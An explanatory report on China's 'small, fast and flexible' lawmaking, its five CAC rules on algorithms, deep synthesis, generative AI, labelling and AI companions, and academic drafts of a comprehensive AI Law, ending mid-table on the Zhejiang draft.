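# China's "small, fast and flexible" legislation and the debate over a comprehensive AI Law

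## What is "small, fast and flexible" legislation?

"Small, fast and flexible" legislation (小快灵立法, *xiao kuai ling lifa*) is a Chinese term for making short legal instruments that each deal with one specific problem and can be drafted and passed quickly. Officials pair it with the "big block" (大块头), a long law that covers a whole field. The usual example of a big block is the Civil Code of 2020, which has 1,260 articles. A prize-winning example of small, fast and flexible legislation is a five-article city regulation on charging electric bicycles. The term describes a way of working and has no legal rank or procedure of its own.

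### Who makes law in China

The National People's Congress (NPC) is China's legislature. Its nearly 3,000 delegates meet once a year for about ten days, and the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC), with about 170 members, legislates for the rest of the year. The Standing Committee passes most national laws, according to *FAQs*, a guide from NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs lawmaking, the full NPC makes the basic laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions, and the Standing Committee makes the others. National norms have three ranks.

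| Instrument | Who makes it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | NPC or NPCSC | Anything within the Constitution; some subjects, such as crimes and the basic civil system, need a law |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council, the central government's cabinet | Implement a law, or govern matters within the State Council's own administrative powers |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and agencies | Implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order; without such a basis it cannot cut people's rights or add to their duties |

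The ranks of legislation differ in how quickly they can be adopted as well as in legal force. A ministry decides on a departmental rule at its own meeting and the head of the ministry signs it, with no vote in the legislature. When a subject falls under two or more ministries, they must either issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation.

The people's congresses of provinces and larger cities make local regulations (地方性法规), which may not contravene laws or administrative regulations. Since 2015 every "city divided into districts" has been able to make them, but only on urban and rural development, ecological conservation, historic preservation and community-level governance. The province must approve a city's regulation before it takes effect. In September 2025 Shen Chunyao, who directs the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission, said there were more than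 14,000 local regulations, compared with 306 national laws and more than 600 administrative and supervisory regulations, as China Daily (2025) reported.

### From a plan to a vote

A national law normally begins as an entry in a plan. The Legislative Affairs Commission, the NPCSC's professional staff, drafts a five-year plan for each legislative term and a plan for each year within it, and the NPCSC's leadership approves them. The annual plans sort projects into tiers. In its 2026 plan, the NPCSC (2026) listed 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. The bottom tier consists of preparatory projects, for which the responsible bodies should do research and prepare drafts. Review follows as circumstances allow, with no committed date.

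A lead drafter, most often a ministry, an NPC committee or the Commission itself, then writes the bill, which can take years. By default, the NPCSC then reviews the bill at three separate sessions, usually with a public comment period of at least 30 days. The bill passes with a majority of all members, and the President signs it. NPC Observer put the usual time from first review to passage at 6 to 14 months, with an average of about ten across 51 bills from the 2018–2023 term.

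The Legislation Law already gives small bills a faster route. Two reviews are enough if the parties have largely reached consensus, and one is enough if the bill is also narrowly focused, or in an emergency.

### Xi's remark

The phrase carries authority because Xi Jinping used it in a speech on 16 November 2020 at a central Party conference on law-based governance. The conference took place in Beijing on 16 and 17 November, according to China Daily's *习近平法治思想 Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law* (2020). The Party journal *Qiushi* published the main part of the speech in 2021, and the Fudan University School of Marxism's teaching booklet *全面贯彻习近平法治思想 统筹推进法治中国建设* (2021) reprints it.

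Xi had just praised the Civil Code as a model and asked for codes in other fields when conditions were ripe. He then said lawmakers should vary the forms of legislation. They could do "some 'big blocks'" and should also do "some 'small, fast and flexible'" ones, so that legislation would be better targeted, more applicable and easier to operate. The remark does not express a preference for short rules over large statutes, since he asked for both and had called for more codes in the sentence before.

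Xi's plainest advice on brevity comes earlier in the speech and concerns only local lawmaking. He complained that some localities had passed regulations that broke or diluted higher-level law. He said local regulations should have local character and as many articles as they need, and that no one should attempt a monumental work where three to five articles solve the problem.

The legislature took this up within days. On 19 November, Li Zhanshu, then the NPCSC's chairman, urged lawmakers to study Xi's legal thought at a national symposium on local legislation in Taiyuan, according to Xinhua's *Top legislator stresses importance of Xi Jinping Thought* (2020). On 23 November he explained the new phrase to the NPCSC's Party group, in a speech that the Fudan University School of Marxism booklet also reprints. Li called the Civil Code a big block and said that not all laws had to be like it. He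 said national lawmakers could also legislate on particular matters of daily life, such as sorting household waste, which he described as a small subject but a large problem.

The NPCSC (2021) approved the annual plan for 2021 in principle on 27 November 2020 and revised it the following April. The plan contains Xi's three aims (targeted, applicable, operable) but not the phrase "small, fast and flexible". Work on large laws also continued. The plan provides for research on environmental, education and administrative codes, and the NPCSC marked the environmental code as passed in the April 2026 version of its plan.

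The 2021 plan also lists the Anti-Food Waste Law, the nearest thing to a national example. Xinmin (2020) reported its first reading on 22 December 2020, and the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Food Waste* (2021) was adopted and took effect on 29 April 2021. The process took about four months, compared with an average of ten. According to DCZ, the Sino-German agricultural centre in Beijing, the law has 32 articles and passed after two reviews. In China Daily's *Legislators intensify efforts* (2022), a senior legislator credited the short timetable to "quicker and more flexible measures", which is close to the slogan.

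The bill was ready for the NPCSC five weeks after Xi spoke, so its drafters had very likely started before then, and the slogan was probably not why it moved so quickly. Narrow lawmaking also predates the slogan. Hebei province had its own food-waste regulation in force on 1 November 2020 (China Daily, *Local legislation against food waste takes targeted approach*, 2022), two weeks before the conference.

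### The three words, and five articles from Changde

No statute defines the phrase, so its meaning comes from how it is used. "Small" (小) means that a law addresses one problem in few articles. Many of the local regulations that go by the name have fewer than 30, according to Peng Bo (2025) in *我国现行地方性法规已达1.4万余件 地方立法“小快灵”带来哪些改变*, a *People's Daily* report on how the method has changed local lawmaking. "Fast" (快) refers to the time between taking up a project and passing it. "Flexible" (灵) is the hardest to translate. "Nimble" might be closer, because the drafters fit the rule to the problem and officials can apply it as it stands, whereas "flexible" can suggest loose wording or wide discretion. The examples are specific and leave little discretion. A 14-article draft regulation in the city of Ningbo lists the tools that people may not use for noisy renovation in residential buildings and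 the hours of the ban, including the midday break from 12:00 to 14:00.

Changde, a city in Hunan province, supplies the cleanest case. Its regulation on the safe charging of electric bicycles in residential compounds has five articles and a little over 800 Chinese characters. Peng gives the dates, all in 2022:

- 29 March: the city formally starts the project.
- 29 June: the city's legislators pass the regulation.
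- 28 July: the standing committee of Hunan's provincial congress approves it.
- 1 October: it takes effect.

Drafting and passage took three months, and provincial approval took 29 days, against a legal maximum of four months. The whole process took about half a year. The text's five articles assign duties to government departments, set requirements for building charging facilities, ban certain conduct and set out liability. Five articles can be enough partly because the Legislation Law tells local legislatures not to repeat, in principle, what higher law already provides, so they can leave out general principles and definitions that exist elsewhere.

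In 2024, Hunan's legislature chose the regulation as one of the province's best examples of small, fast and flexible legislation. The award is evidence of what officials admire in a law. The case shows that a city can legislate this way, but Peng gives no figures on fires or enforcement before and after the regulation, so it is unclear how well the regulation works.

The label is sometimes used more loosely. Peng also applies it to a Sichuan regulation promoting the province's cuisine, whose 29 articles cover coordination between departments, the supply chain, the training of cooks and the preservation of food culture. This is closer to a short industrial policy than to a rule about one problem. The term means little if legislation qualifies just by being short, so it is more useful to apply it only to legislation that is small, fast and flexible.

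### Terms that are easy to confuse with it

The closest related concept is "small incision" (小切口) lawmaking. In his speech of 23 November, Li gave the expression two senses: a modest subject in place of a grand title, and a text with no more articles than it needs. Both describe a law's size rather than how quickly it is made, and a law on one narrow question can take years to draft. Legislation can also be fast without being small. *地方立法程序优化问题研究*, a study of how to improve local legislative procedure, treats "fast legislation" as a separate procedure.

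Temporary and pilot rules have a different purpose, which is to test an approach before legislators commit to it. An Chenxi's article on experimental legislation, *在经验与规范之间* (2015), describes a process of repeated trial and error from which lawmakers derive general rules. Such rules usually apply for a limited time or in a limited area. The NPC or NPCSC can authorise the State Council to regulate a subject ahead of a law, normally for no more than five years, or can suspend parts of an existing law in a set area for a set period. Special economic zones can go further and depart from national law to pursue reform. This power began with Guangdong and Fujian in 1981, and Wang Jianxue (2022) argued in *改革型地方立法变通机制的反思与重构* that it is in tension with the constitutional principle of legal unity. Changde had no such power, so its regulation must comply with higher law, and a regulation of this kind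 remains in force until someone changes it. A city may use a short rule as a trial, but not every "small, fast and flexible" rule is one.

Agile governance, a term from international policy writing, means regulating in cycles, in which regulators issue a rule, watch what happens, consult the firms concerned and revise. The Chinese phrase "small, fast and flexible" describes how lawmakers produce an instrument and the form it takes, not whether anyone revisits it afterwards.

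### Criticisms and replies

Much of the relevant criticism concerns piecemeal or hurried lawmaking in general, so it may not fully apply to "small, fast and flexible" legislation.

There is good evidence that city regulations duplicate one another. Between March 2015 and February 2020, provincial standing committees approved 1,864 regulations from 322 cities and prefectures. Huang Zhe (2023), in *设区的市立法同质化问题之破解*, a study of sameness in city lawmaking, found needless resemblance in their subjects, structure and wording, and traced it to weak drafting capacity, poor technique and gaps in the system. Short texts partly address this, because five articles leave little room for borrowed general provisions. But they do not stop a hundred cities from each passing five articles on the same subject, and speed makes imitation easier.

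A national example of the complaint about haste is the Civil Procedure Law, which the NPCSC amended in December 2021 after only two reviews, without substantive change to the disputed parts of the draft. Liu Zhewei (2023), in *理论界的失语？*, concluded that legal scholars had hardly been heard because they had little time to respond, poor access to information and few platforms. Defenders of quick procedure can point out that the shorter routes require broad consensus, and that courts had first tested these reforms in pilots. Liu saw the pilots as a way to avoid the debate. He proposed giving scholars more room to speak at the review stage, where they could offset the institutional interests of the Supreme People's Court, which had led the drafting. Because the case concerns an amendment to a long statute, it is relevant to "fast" legislation but hardly to "small" legislation.

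Fragmentation is the most serious criticism, since it applies even when every rule is good. In *解法典时代的立法模式变革与反思*, a critique of the drift from codes to special laws, Xia Wei (2024) argued that the growing number of special laws had bloated the legal system and made its norms overlap without making it work much better. Xia wanted legislators to return to caution. *论数据立法权的央地分配*, on how the centre and localities should divide the power to legislate on data, warns that a patchwork of local regulations can discourage companies from taking part in the market, and recommends a national law for questions such as data ownership and trade.

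The official reply is "recording and review" (备案审查). Lawmaking bodies below the NPCSC must file each new instrument with a higher authority within 30 days, and reviewers there can press for correction or, ultimately, annulment. Wang Liwan (2024) argued in *备案审查的国家治理功能* that this system helps to overcome fragmented governance while leaving local lawmakers room to experiment. The NPCSC received 2,309 documents in 2025, including 888 provincial and 1,088 city or prefecture regulations, according to the Legislative Affairs Commission's *关于2025年备案审查工作情况的报告* (2025). But reviewers mainly check whether an instrument conflicts with higher law, exceeds the lawmaking body's authority or violates procedure. They have no mandate to merge many lawful rules into one coherent whole, as a code or a large statute would. Departmental rules are filed with the State Council, not the NPCSC.

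That last point matters for artificial intelligence. In the next paragraph of his 2020 speech, Xi listed AI among the technologies that had developed faster than the law, and Chinese regulators have since governed it largely through departmental rules.

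## How far do China's AI rules fit the pattern?

Five instruments in force since 2022 contain most of China's AI-specific duties. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led all five, and two to six other agencies co-signed each. Four are departmental rules. The fifth, on labelling, ranks lower. The CAC calls it a "normative document" (规范性文件), which spells out duties that already exist elsewhere. The NPC passed none of the five, so "small, fast and flexible" can only describe their style.

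Chinese scholars apply the phrase to China's AI rules. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the approach "small, fast and targeted" in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). Zhang described it as iterative, focused on applications and driven by concrete problems.

### The five instruments

| Subject | Rank | Issuers | Articles | Public draft | Issued | In force | Draft to force |
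|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Departmental rule | 4 | 35 | 27 Aug 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 1 Mar 2022 | 6 months |
| Deep synthesis | Departmental rule | 3 | 25 | 28 Jan 2022 | 25 Nov 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 11½ months |
| Generative AI (interim) | Departmental rule | 7 | 24 | Apr 2023 | 10 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 4 months |
| Content labelling | Normative document | 4 | 14 | 14 Sep 2024 | 7 Mar 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 11½ months |
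| Human-like services (interim) | Departmental rule | 5 | 30 or more | 27 Dec 2025 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | 6½ months |

**Recommendation algorithms.** These systems choose what users see in news feeds, online shops and search results. Zhang says the rule responds to worries about information bubbles, manipulation of public opinion, unfair competition and opaque decisions. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Stanford's DigiChina project, require platforms to explain the basic principles of their algorithms and let users switch recommendations off. Platforms may not use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices. Companies that dispatch workers by algorithm must protect those workers' pay and rest.

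Deep synthesis software generates or alters text, voices, faces, video and virtual scenes. The deep synthesis provisions were written to address convincing fakes. They require providers to verify users' real identities, check users' inputs and the outputs, and label the outputs. Anyone who edits another person's face or voice needs that person's separate consent. App stores and companies that supply the technology also have some duties.

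China's interim measures on generative AI require providers to train on data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and take responsibility for what their services generate. When providers find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report the matter. Zhang says the measures were introduced because the new systems were general tools, so harm could arise almost anywhere.

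**Content labelling.** The labelling measures deal with the single question of how people can tell that something is synthetic.

**Human-like services.** The CAC's Order No. 21 addresses emotional dependence on AI companions. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent showed signs of dependence on AI. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. If a user threatens suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

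### How filing and security assessment work

The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms created the filing procedure (备案) that later rules borrow. It applies to services "with public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that can shape opinion or move people to act. The steps are:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to publish.
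2. The national or provincial CAC office checks that the materials are complete. If they are, it has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. If they are not, it must refuse within the same period and give reasons.
3. The provider displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
4. The provider updates the filing within 10 working days of any change, and cancels it within 20 working days of closing the service.

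On paper, filing is registration after launch, and officials have no stated ground for refusing a complete file. Security assessment is a separate, substantive requirement. The provider assesses its own service under other state regulations, and the CAC and its partner agencies can also run their own assessments and set a deadline for corrections. A provider that fails to file first faces a warning. If it refuses to correct the failure or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

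The deep synthesis provisions apply this procedure to providers and extend it to their technical suppliers. They also require a security assessment for tools that edit faces or voices. A single article of the generative AI measures sets the same threshold and requires the same filing. The labelling measures require providers to include their labelling materials when they file or undergo assessment. By August 2024 the registry held 2,579 entries, of which 1,919 were for deep synthesis, according to a count cited by Wang, Zhu and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*.

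The 2026 measures on human-like services go further. A provider must complete an assessment before launch and send the report to the provincial CAC office, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). It must do so again after a major technical change, or when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check the assessment and filing before they list the app.

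Practice has also moved beyond the text of the rules. The generative AI measures mention only the algorithm filing, but *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie Shipo and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Han Kun firm, lists filing or registering the generative service itself among providers' duties. Wang and colleagues say providers register before they offer a service, which is stricter than the 2022 text's deadline of ten days after launch.

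### One duty in three versions

The duty to label synthetic content is the best example of iteration, because regulators revisited it three times and made it more precise each time.

The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms covers the labelling of synthetic content in one sentence, which requires a platform that finds unlabelled synthetic content to label it before letting it spread further. The rule doesn't specify what the label should look like or how a platform would recognise the content, and it puts no labelling duty on whoever made the content.

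The deep synthesis provisions moved the labelling duty to the provider of the tool. From January 2023 the provider had to add a technical mark to everything the tool generated, in a way that did not interfere with use. Where the public might be misled, as with cloned voices, swapped faces or text that imitates a person, it also had to add a conspicuous label. For other content it had to offer users a labelling function. The provisions also banned removing or hiding the marks. The generative AI measures of August 2023 added no new labelling duties and referred providers to these provisions.

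The 2025 measures turned the two marks into a system. An explicit label is one that people can see or hear, and the measures give its position for each medium: for video, on the opening frame and around the player. An implicit label sits in the file's metadata and records that the content is synthetic, who provided it and a content number. Platforms then read the metadata and sort what users post:

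- If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it is.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected.

A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day and supplies the technical methods, with worked examples. The CAC said in its published answers that it had left some things voluntary, including watermarks in multimedia files, because they were technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. The rules also let a user ask for content without a visible label if the service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months.

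Zhang's word "iterative" fits this sequence well. Over three and a half years, the regulators imposed a vague duty, worked out which party should bear it, and then wrote the technical details.

### What a quick revision changed

The generative AI measures show a different kind of flexibility, in the move from draft to final text. The CAC approved the final version on 23 May 2023, the month after it published the draft, and the other agencies had signed by 10 July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three months an "unusually quick turnaround". *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), by Cai Peng for the law firm Zhong Lun, sets the two texts side by side.

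| Point | April draft (21 articles) | Final text (24 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products serving the public | Services to the public; research and internal use are outside |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
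| Bad output | Retrain within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report; no deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No fine of its own; warnings, corrections or suspension |

Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* describes the change as a move from regulating outcomes to regulating process. This matters for language models because no developer could guarantee that every answer would be true, so a rule requiring it would have put every provider in breach immediately. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) interprets the looser text as an acknowledgement that China needed to compete in AI.

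Some of the loosening was smaller than it looks. The final text dropped the draft's requirement that users give their real identities, but the deep synthesis provisions already required this, and their definition of deep synthesis covers chatbots. The regulators also added powers, including the power to have foreign services blocked for breaking Chinese rules.

### Are they small, fast and flexible?

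Only the labelling measures are clearly small, with 14 articles on one duty. The human-like services measures are narrow in subject and became narrower during drafting. The December 2025 draft covered emotional interaction in general, while the final text covers only sustained emotional interaction and expressly excludes customer service, work assistants and education. But they still have at least 30 articles and regulate training data, user agreements, minors, elderly users, chat records and how users leave the service.

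The other three are broad. The generative AI measures have 24 articles, which is short enough for the label, but they apply to almost any public service that generates text, images, audio or video. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) calls them China's "first comprehensive AI regulation". The rule on recommendation algorithms has 35 articles and covers subjects ranging from fake news to competition between platforms. Its definition of recommendation already includes "generative or synthetic-type" algorithms, so the later rules overlap with it. A company that runs an AI companion must now comply with all five instruments.

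Only some of China's AI rules were made quickly. The time from public draft to issue was about three months for generative AI, three and a half for human-like services, four for recommendation algorithms, six for labelling and ten for deep synthesis. The deep synthesis provisions were no faster than the average national law, although the two periods start at slightly different points. The low legal rank of the quicker rules partly explains their speed.

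Not every rule began as a reaction to a new problem. At least the early rules were part of a programme: in September 2021 the CAC and eight other departments issued a guiding opinion, quoted in a translation by CSIS, a Washington research institute, that aimed to build a comprehensive structure for governing algorithms within about three years. The pace has since picked up. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues (2026) counted four AI documents within a few weeks in spring 2026, including trial measures on ethics review and a draft on digital humans.

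The human-like services measures do worst on flexibility because they are hard to apply as written. Roeingh finds the phrase "sustained emotional interaction" vague and reports that providers had to decide for themselves what it covers. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also criticise the definitions and find it unclear which companies in the supply chain the measures bind. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

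The measures had an immediate effect, as several large companies chose to leave the field. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion service on 30 June 2026, and Alibaba's Qianwen did so on 15 July, the day the measures came into force. ByteDance's Doubao, with roughly 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000, which is unlikely to have worried companies of that size. The uncertain boundary, the assessment and the regulators' power to stop a service are more plausible reasons, though the closures alone are not enough to tell which of these mattered.

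### Other piecemeal routes

Chinese lawmakers also regulate AI by adding to existing laws. In October 2025 the NPCSC amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI that took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The addition is small and gives companies no specific duties, but it matters because a national law now mentions AI safety supervision.

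China is taking the slower route of regulating automated driving through a large statute. On 25 August 2026 the State Council submitted a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the NPCSC that includes a safety regime for automated vehicles, as People's Daily (2026) reported in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*. The bill also covers matters such as drunk driving. Wang and colleagues cite an April 2021 news report on a proposed revision that already addressed whether automated cars could use the roads. More than five years passed between that proposal and the 2026 bill.

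On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data for AI. Xinhua counted twelve measures in three areas, covering property rights in data, payment for data, controls on the risks of AI companies' outputs, and liability when data is transferred. The document is shorter than a typical statute, but it covers the whole supply of data to the AI industry. It is still a draft policy open for comment.

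Local AI regulations fit the label least. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on promoting the AI industry has 73 articles in seven chapters, with only ten articles in the chapter on governance. The rest deal mainly with support such as research funding, computing power, public data and talent. One governance article sorts AI by risk. High-risk uses need assessment in advance, while medium- and low-risk uses need disclosure in advance and tracking afterwards. The article leaves the detailed grading to a later document from the city government.

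Hangzhou's 2026 draft is just as broad. According to Huang Jiahuan's *首次将"开源开放"设为独立章节 杭州"AI新规"请你来提意见* (2026), it has a whole chapter on open source and provisions on computing power, copyright in training data, one-person companies and AI in public decisions. It is one of many local drafts. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the weekly news magazine Outlook, found draft regulations at first review in Jiangsu province and in Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen, and a Guangzhou draft about to go to its third review.

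Wang and colleagues, writing before this wave of drafts, judged that local rules mostly repeated existing provisions and promoted industry. The new drafts collect the national duties on filing, assessment, ethics review and labelling, but some also add to them. Jiangsu's draft would let people demand an understandable explanation of an algorithmic decision in fields such as health care, finance and justice. Hangzhou's would address employers who use AI as a pretext for layoffs. The experts and local lawmakers Outlook interviewed still wanted national legislation on citizens' rights, governance across regions and liability for harm caused by AI.

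## What is the proposed AI Law, and how far has it come?

The proposed AI Law (人工智能法) is a national statute that would set duties and penalties and designate regulators for AI as a whole. By early December 2026, no official draft was public and the NPCSC had not reviewed a bill. Official mentions of the law have so far been limited to entries in annual plans and remarks by officials. Chinese academics have written complete bills of their own, which have no legal force but give the best available idea of what such a law might contain.

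### The official record

In its 2023 legislative plan, the State Council listed a draft AI Law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the NPCSC. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the first academic draft, dates the announcement to May, a few months after ChatGPT became famous. The 2024 plan listed the draft again. A listing means that ministries should work on a bill, but it sets no deadline and does not bind the NPCSC, which controls its own agenda.

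In 2025 the State Council dropped the named bill and promised only to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. This was a weaker commitment, because almost any AI legislation would meet it. The AI article that the NPCSC added to the Cybersecurity Law that October was arguably enough.

The wording became firmer in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields that year, Qin Jianxing (2026) reported in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. On 11 May the State Council and the NPCSC both published their plans for the year. In its plan, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) for AI's healthy development, according to Legal Daily (2026) in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议*. Another rule about a single problem would not be comprehensive, but the Chinese word for legislation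 also covers administrative regulations, so the State Council could keep its promise without an NPC law. In the same plan, the State Council also called for faster legislation on particular subjects, including data, computing power, algorithms and important applications.

The NPCSC's 2026 plan is more reserved, placing AI in the lowest tier alongside online violence, support for agriculture, and the fiscal and tax system. This tier assigns research and drafting to unnamed "relevant parties" without committing the NPCSC to any action. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a short summary of the two plans, does not mention AI.

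However, the tier is a poor guide to timing. The Legislative Affairs Commission announced ten bills for the NPCSC's August session, as People's Daily (2026) reported in *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况*. None was about AI, but one would amend the Lawyers Law, which the plan lists in the same preparatory tier, and another would revise the National Defence Mobilisation Law, which the plan does not name. The plan also allows the NPCSC to take up unlisted bills that carry out Party decisions, including decisions on "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth driven by advanced technology. An AI bill could therefore arrive quickly if the Party leadership wanted one.

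The most direct statements have come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's economic planning agency. On 31 July 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the NDRC would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law", as Han Zhongnan (2026) reported in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Jiang used the name that the State Council had dropped from its plan the year before. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation that would form the main structure of China's AI law. According to Qin, Wang said the government would first sum up its experience of governing AI, and would also improve narrower legislation and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system.

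The NDRC can draft a bill and press other ministries to agree to it, but it cannot put it to a vote. Neither official gave a date or named a lead drafter. If the State Council submitted a bill in early 2027 and review took the usual ten months or so, the bill would pass near the end of that year.

### Permits for a list of risky AI

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the earliest of the three main drafts in August 2023. The English text, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), has 73 articles in seven chapters. The draft would create a National AI Office responsible for both AI development and regulation.

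The Office's main tool would be a negative list, which China already uses for foreign investment. Products and services on the list would need a permit, while everything else would only need to be filed. The Office would draw up the list and update it regularly, considering how important a product is to the economy and society and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it.

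A company would need the permit before it developed a listed product as well as before it offered one. This goes further than the generative AI measures, which leave research alone. The applicant would have to be a Chinese legal person with a Chinese citizen in charge, and would need specialist safety staff, ethics review, a quality-management system and emergency procedures. The process would run as follows:

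1. The company submits its safety assessment, technical documents and proof that it meets the conditions.
2. The Office checks the application within 10 working days and can ask for missing material.
3. The Office grants or refuses the permit within 45 days of accepting the application. It can take another 10 days if it explains why.
4. The company displays the permit number. It must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk.

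The last step could burden developers that update their models often. Providers of unlisted products would file within 10 working days of launch, under a procedure that closely follows the existing one for recommendation algorithms.

The draft does not specify what belongs on the list, which the Office would publish at least six months before the law took effect. The law could therefore become a light regime with few listed products or a licensing system for much of the industry.

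Developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, would have extra duties whether or not their models were on the list. They would have to set fair terms for the companies that use the models, stop serving those that seriously break the law, and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. A company working without a permit could be fined up to 4 percent of its previous year's revenue, whereas one that ignores the current filing rule for recommendation algorithms faces a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. The drafting is rough in places. For example, the article on the permit fine refers to the wrong provision, one about the public's right to ask for clarification.

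The CASS group has since revised its text. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) records a first update on 7 September 2023, and version 2.0 was out by 2024. Six of the seven drafters of the rival scholars' draft joined Zhou Hui of CASS in a symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024). The journal's editors wrote in their introduction that the aims, structure and specific rules of an AI law were all still in dispute.

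### A tier for "critical AI"

The rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), appeared in March 2024. Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun wrote it with four other legal academics and an engineer from a government research institute for information technology. Its 96 articles would create no general permit system, so a company would need a licence only where another law or administrative regulation required one.

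The draft reserves its strictest duties for "critical AI", which covers:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use;
- other kinds named in laws or administrative regulations.

The draft gives no figures for the foundation-model threshold, so regulators would have to set them. Regulators would also identify critical systems and notify the providers, who would have seven working days to register. Developers and providers of critical AI would need a security department, a named person in charge and an emergency plan, and would have to assess the risks at least once a year. Developers of general-purpose AI would have to use "value alignment" techniques, which make a system act in line with human values, and report the results of regular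 safety assessments.

Existing ministries would each supervise AI in their own fields under a national coordinating mechanism, without a new AI office. They could question companies, copy records, inspect premises, run random tests on critical AI and, with approval, seize equipment.

Wang and colleagues contrast the centralised, precautionary Model Law with the scholars' more flexible, tiered draft. The contrast holds for permits and regulators but not for penalties. The scholars' draft allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover for serious violations, compared with 50 million yuan or 4 percent under the Model Law.

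The scholars' draft favours developers on training data. It would let them use copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differed from the material's original purpose, did not interfere with its normal use and did not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would still have to label the source prominently, which could be difficult for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

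The liability rules depend on the type of AI and on who caused the harm. An ordinary provider pays if it failed in its duties under the law. A provider of critical AI must pay unless it can prove that it was not at fault, so the injured person does not have to show what went wrong inside the system. Users pay for harm they cause through their own fault. When a user infringes someone's rights with an AI service, the victim can notify the provider, and a provider that does not act promptly shares liability for the additional damage.

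Zhang (2024) argued separately, in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, for a general-part statute (总则式) that would leave details to later rules. This draft is more detailed than that, with separate articles on courts, news, medicine, social media bots, biometric recognition, self-driving cars and credit scoring.

### Matching the system to the task

Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released the newest draft of the AI Law on 24 September 2026. Version 1.0 has 99 articles in eight chapters, according to *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (Chen Qingyuan, 2026), an interview for Red Star News. The team began with 174 articles and cut them over nearly six months and five rounds of revision. It visited more than 20 companies and worked at the same time on two draft regulations for Hangzhou, one of them on AI.

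Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, explained the draft's central idea in the interview. In Sun's view, the danger comes from a mismatch between three things rather than from the power of the machine. The draft grades each of them:

| Dimension | What assessors look at | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (能) | Autonomy, access to tools, ability to run continuously and to change its surroundings | Assistance, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution |
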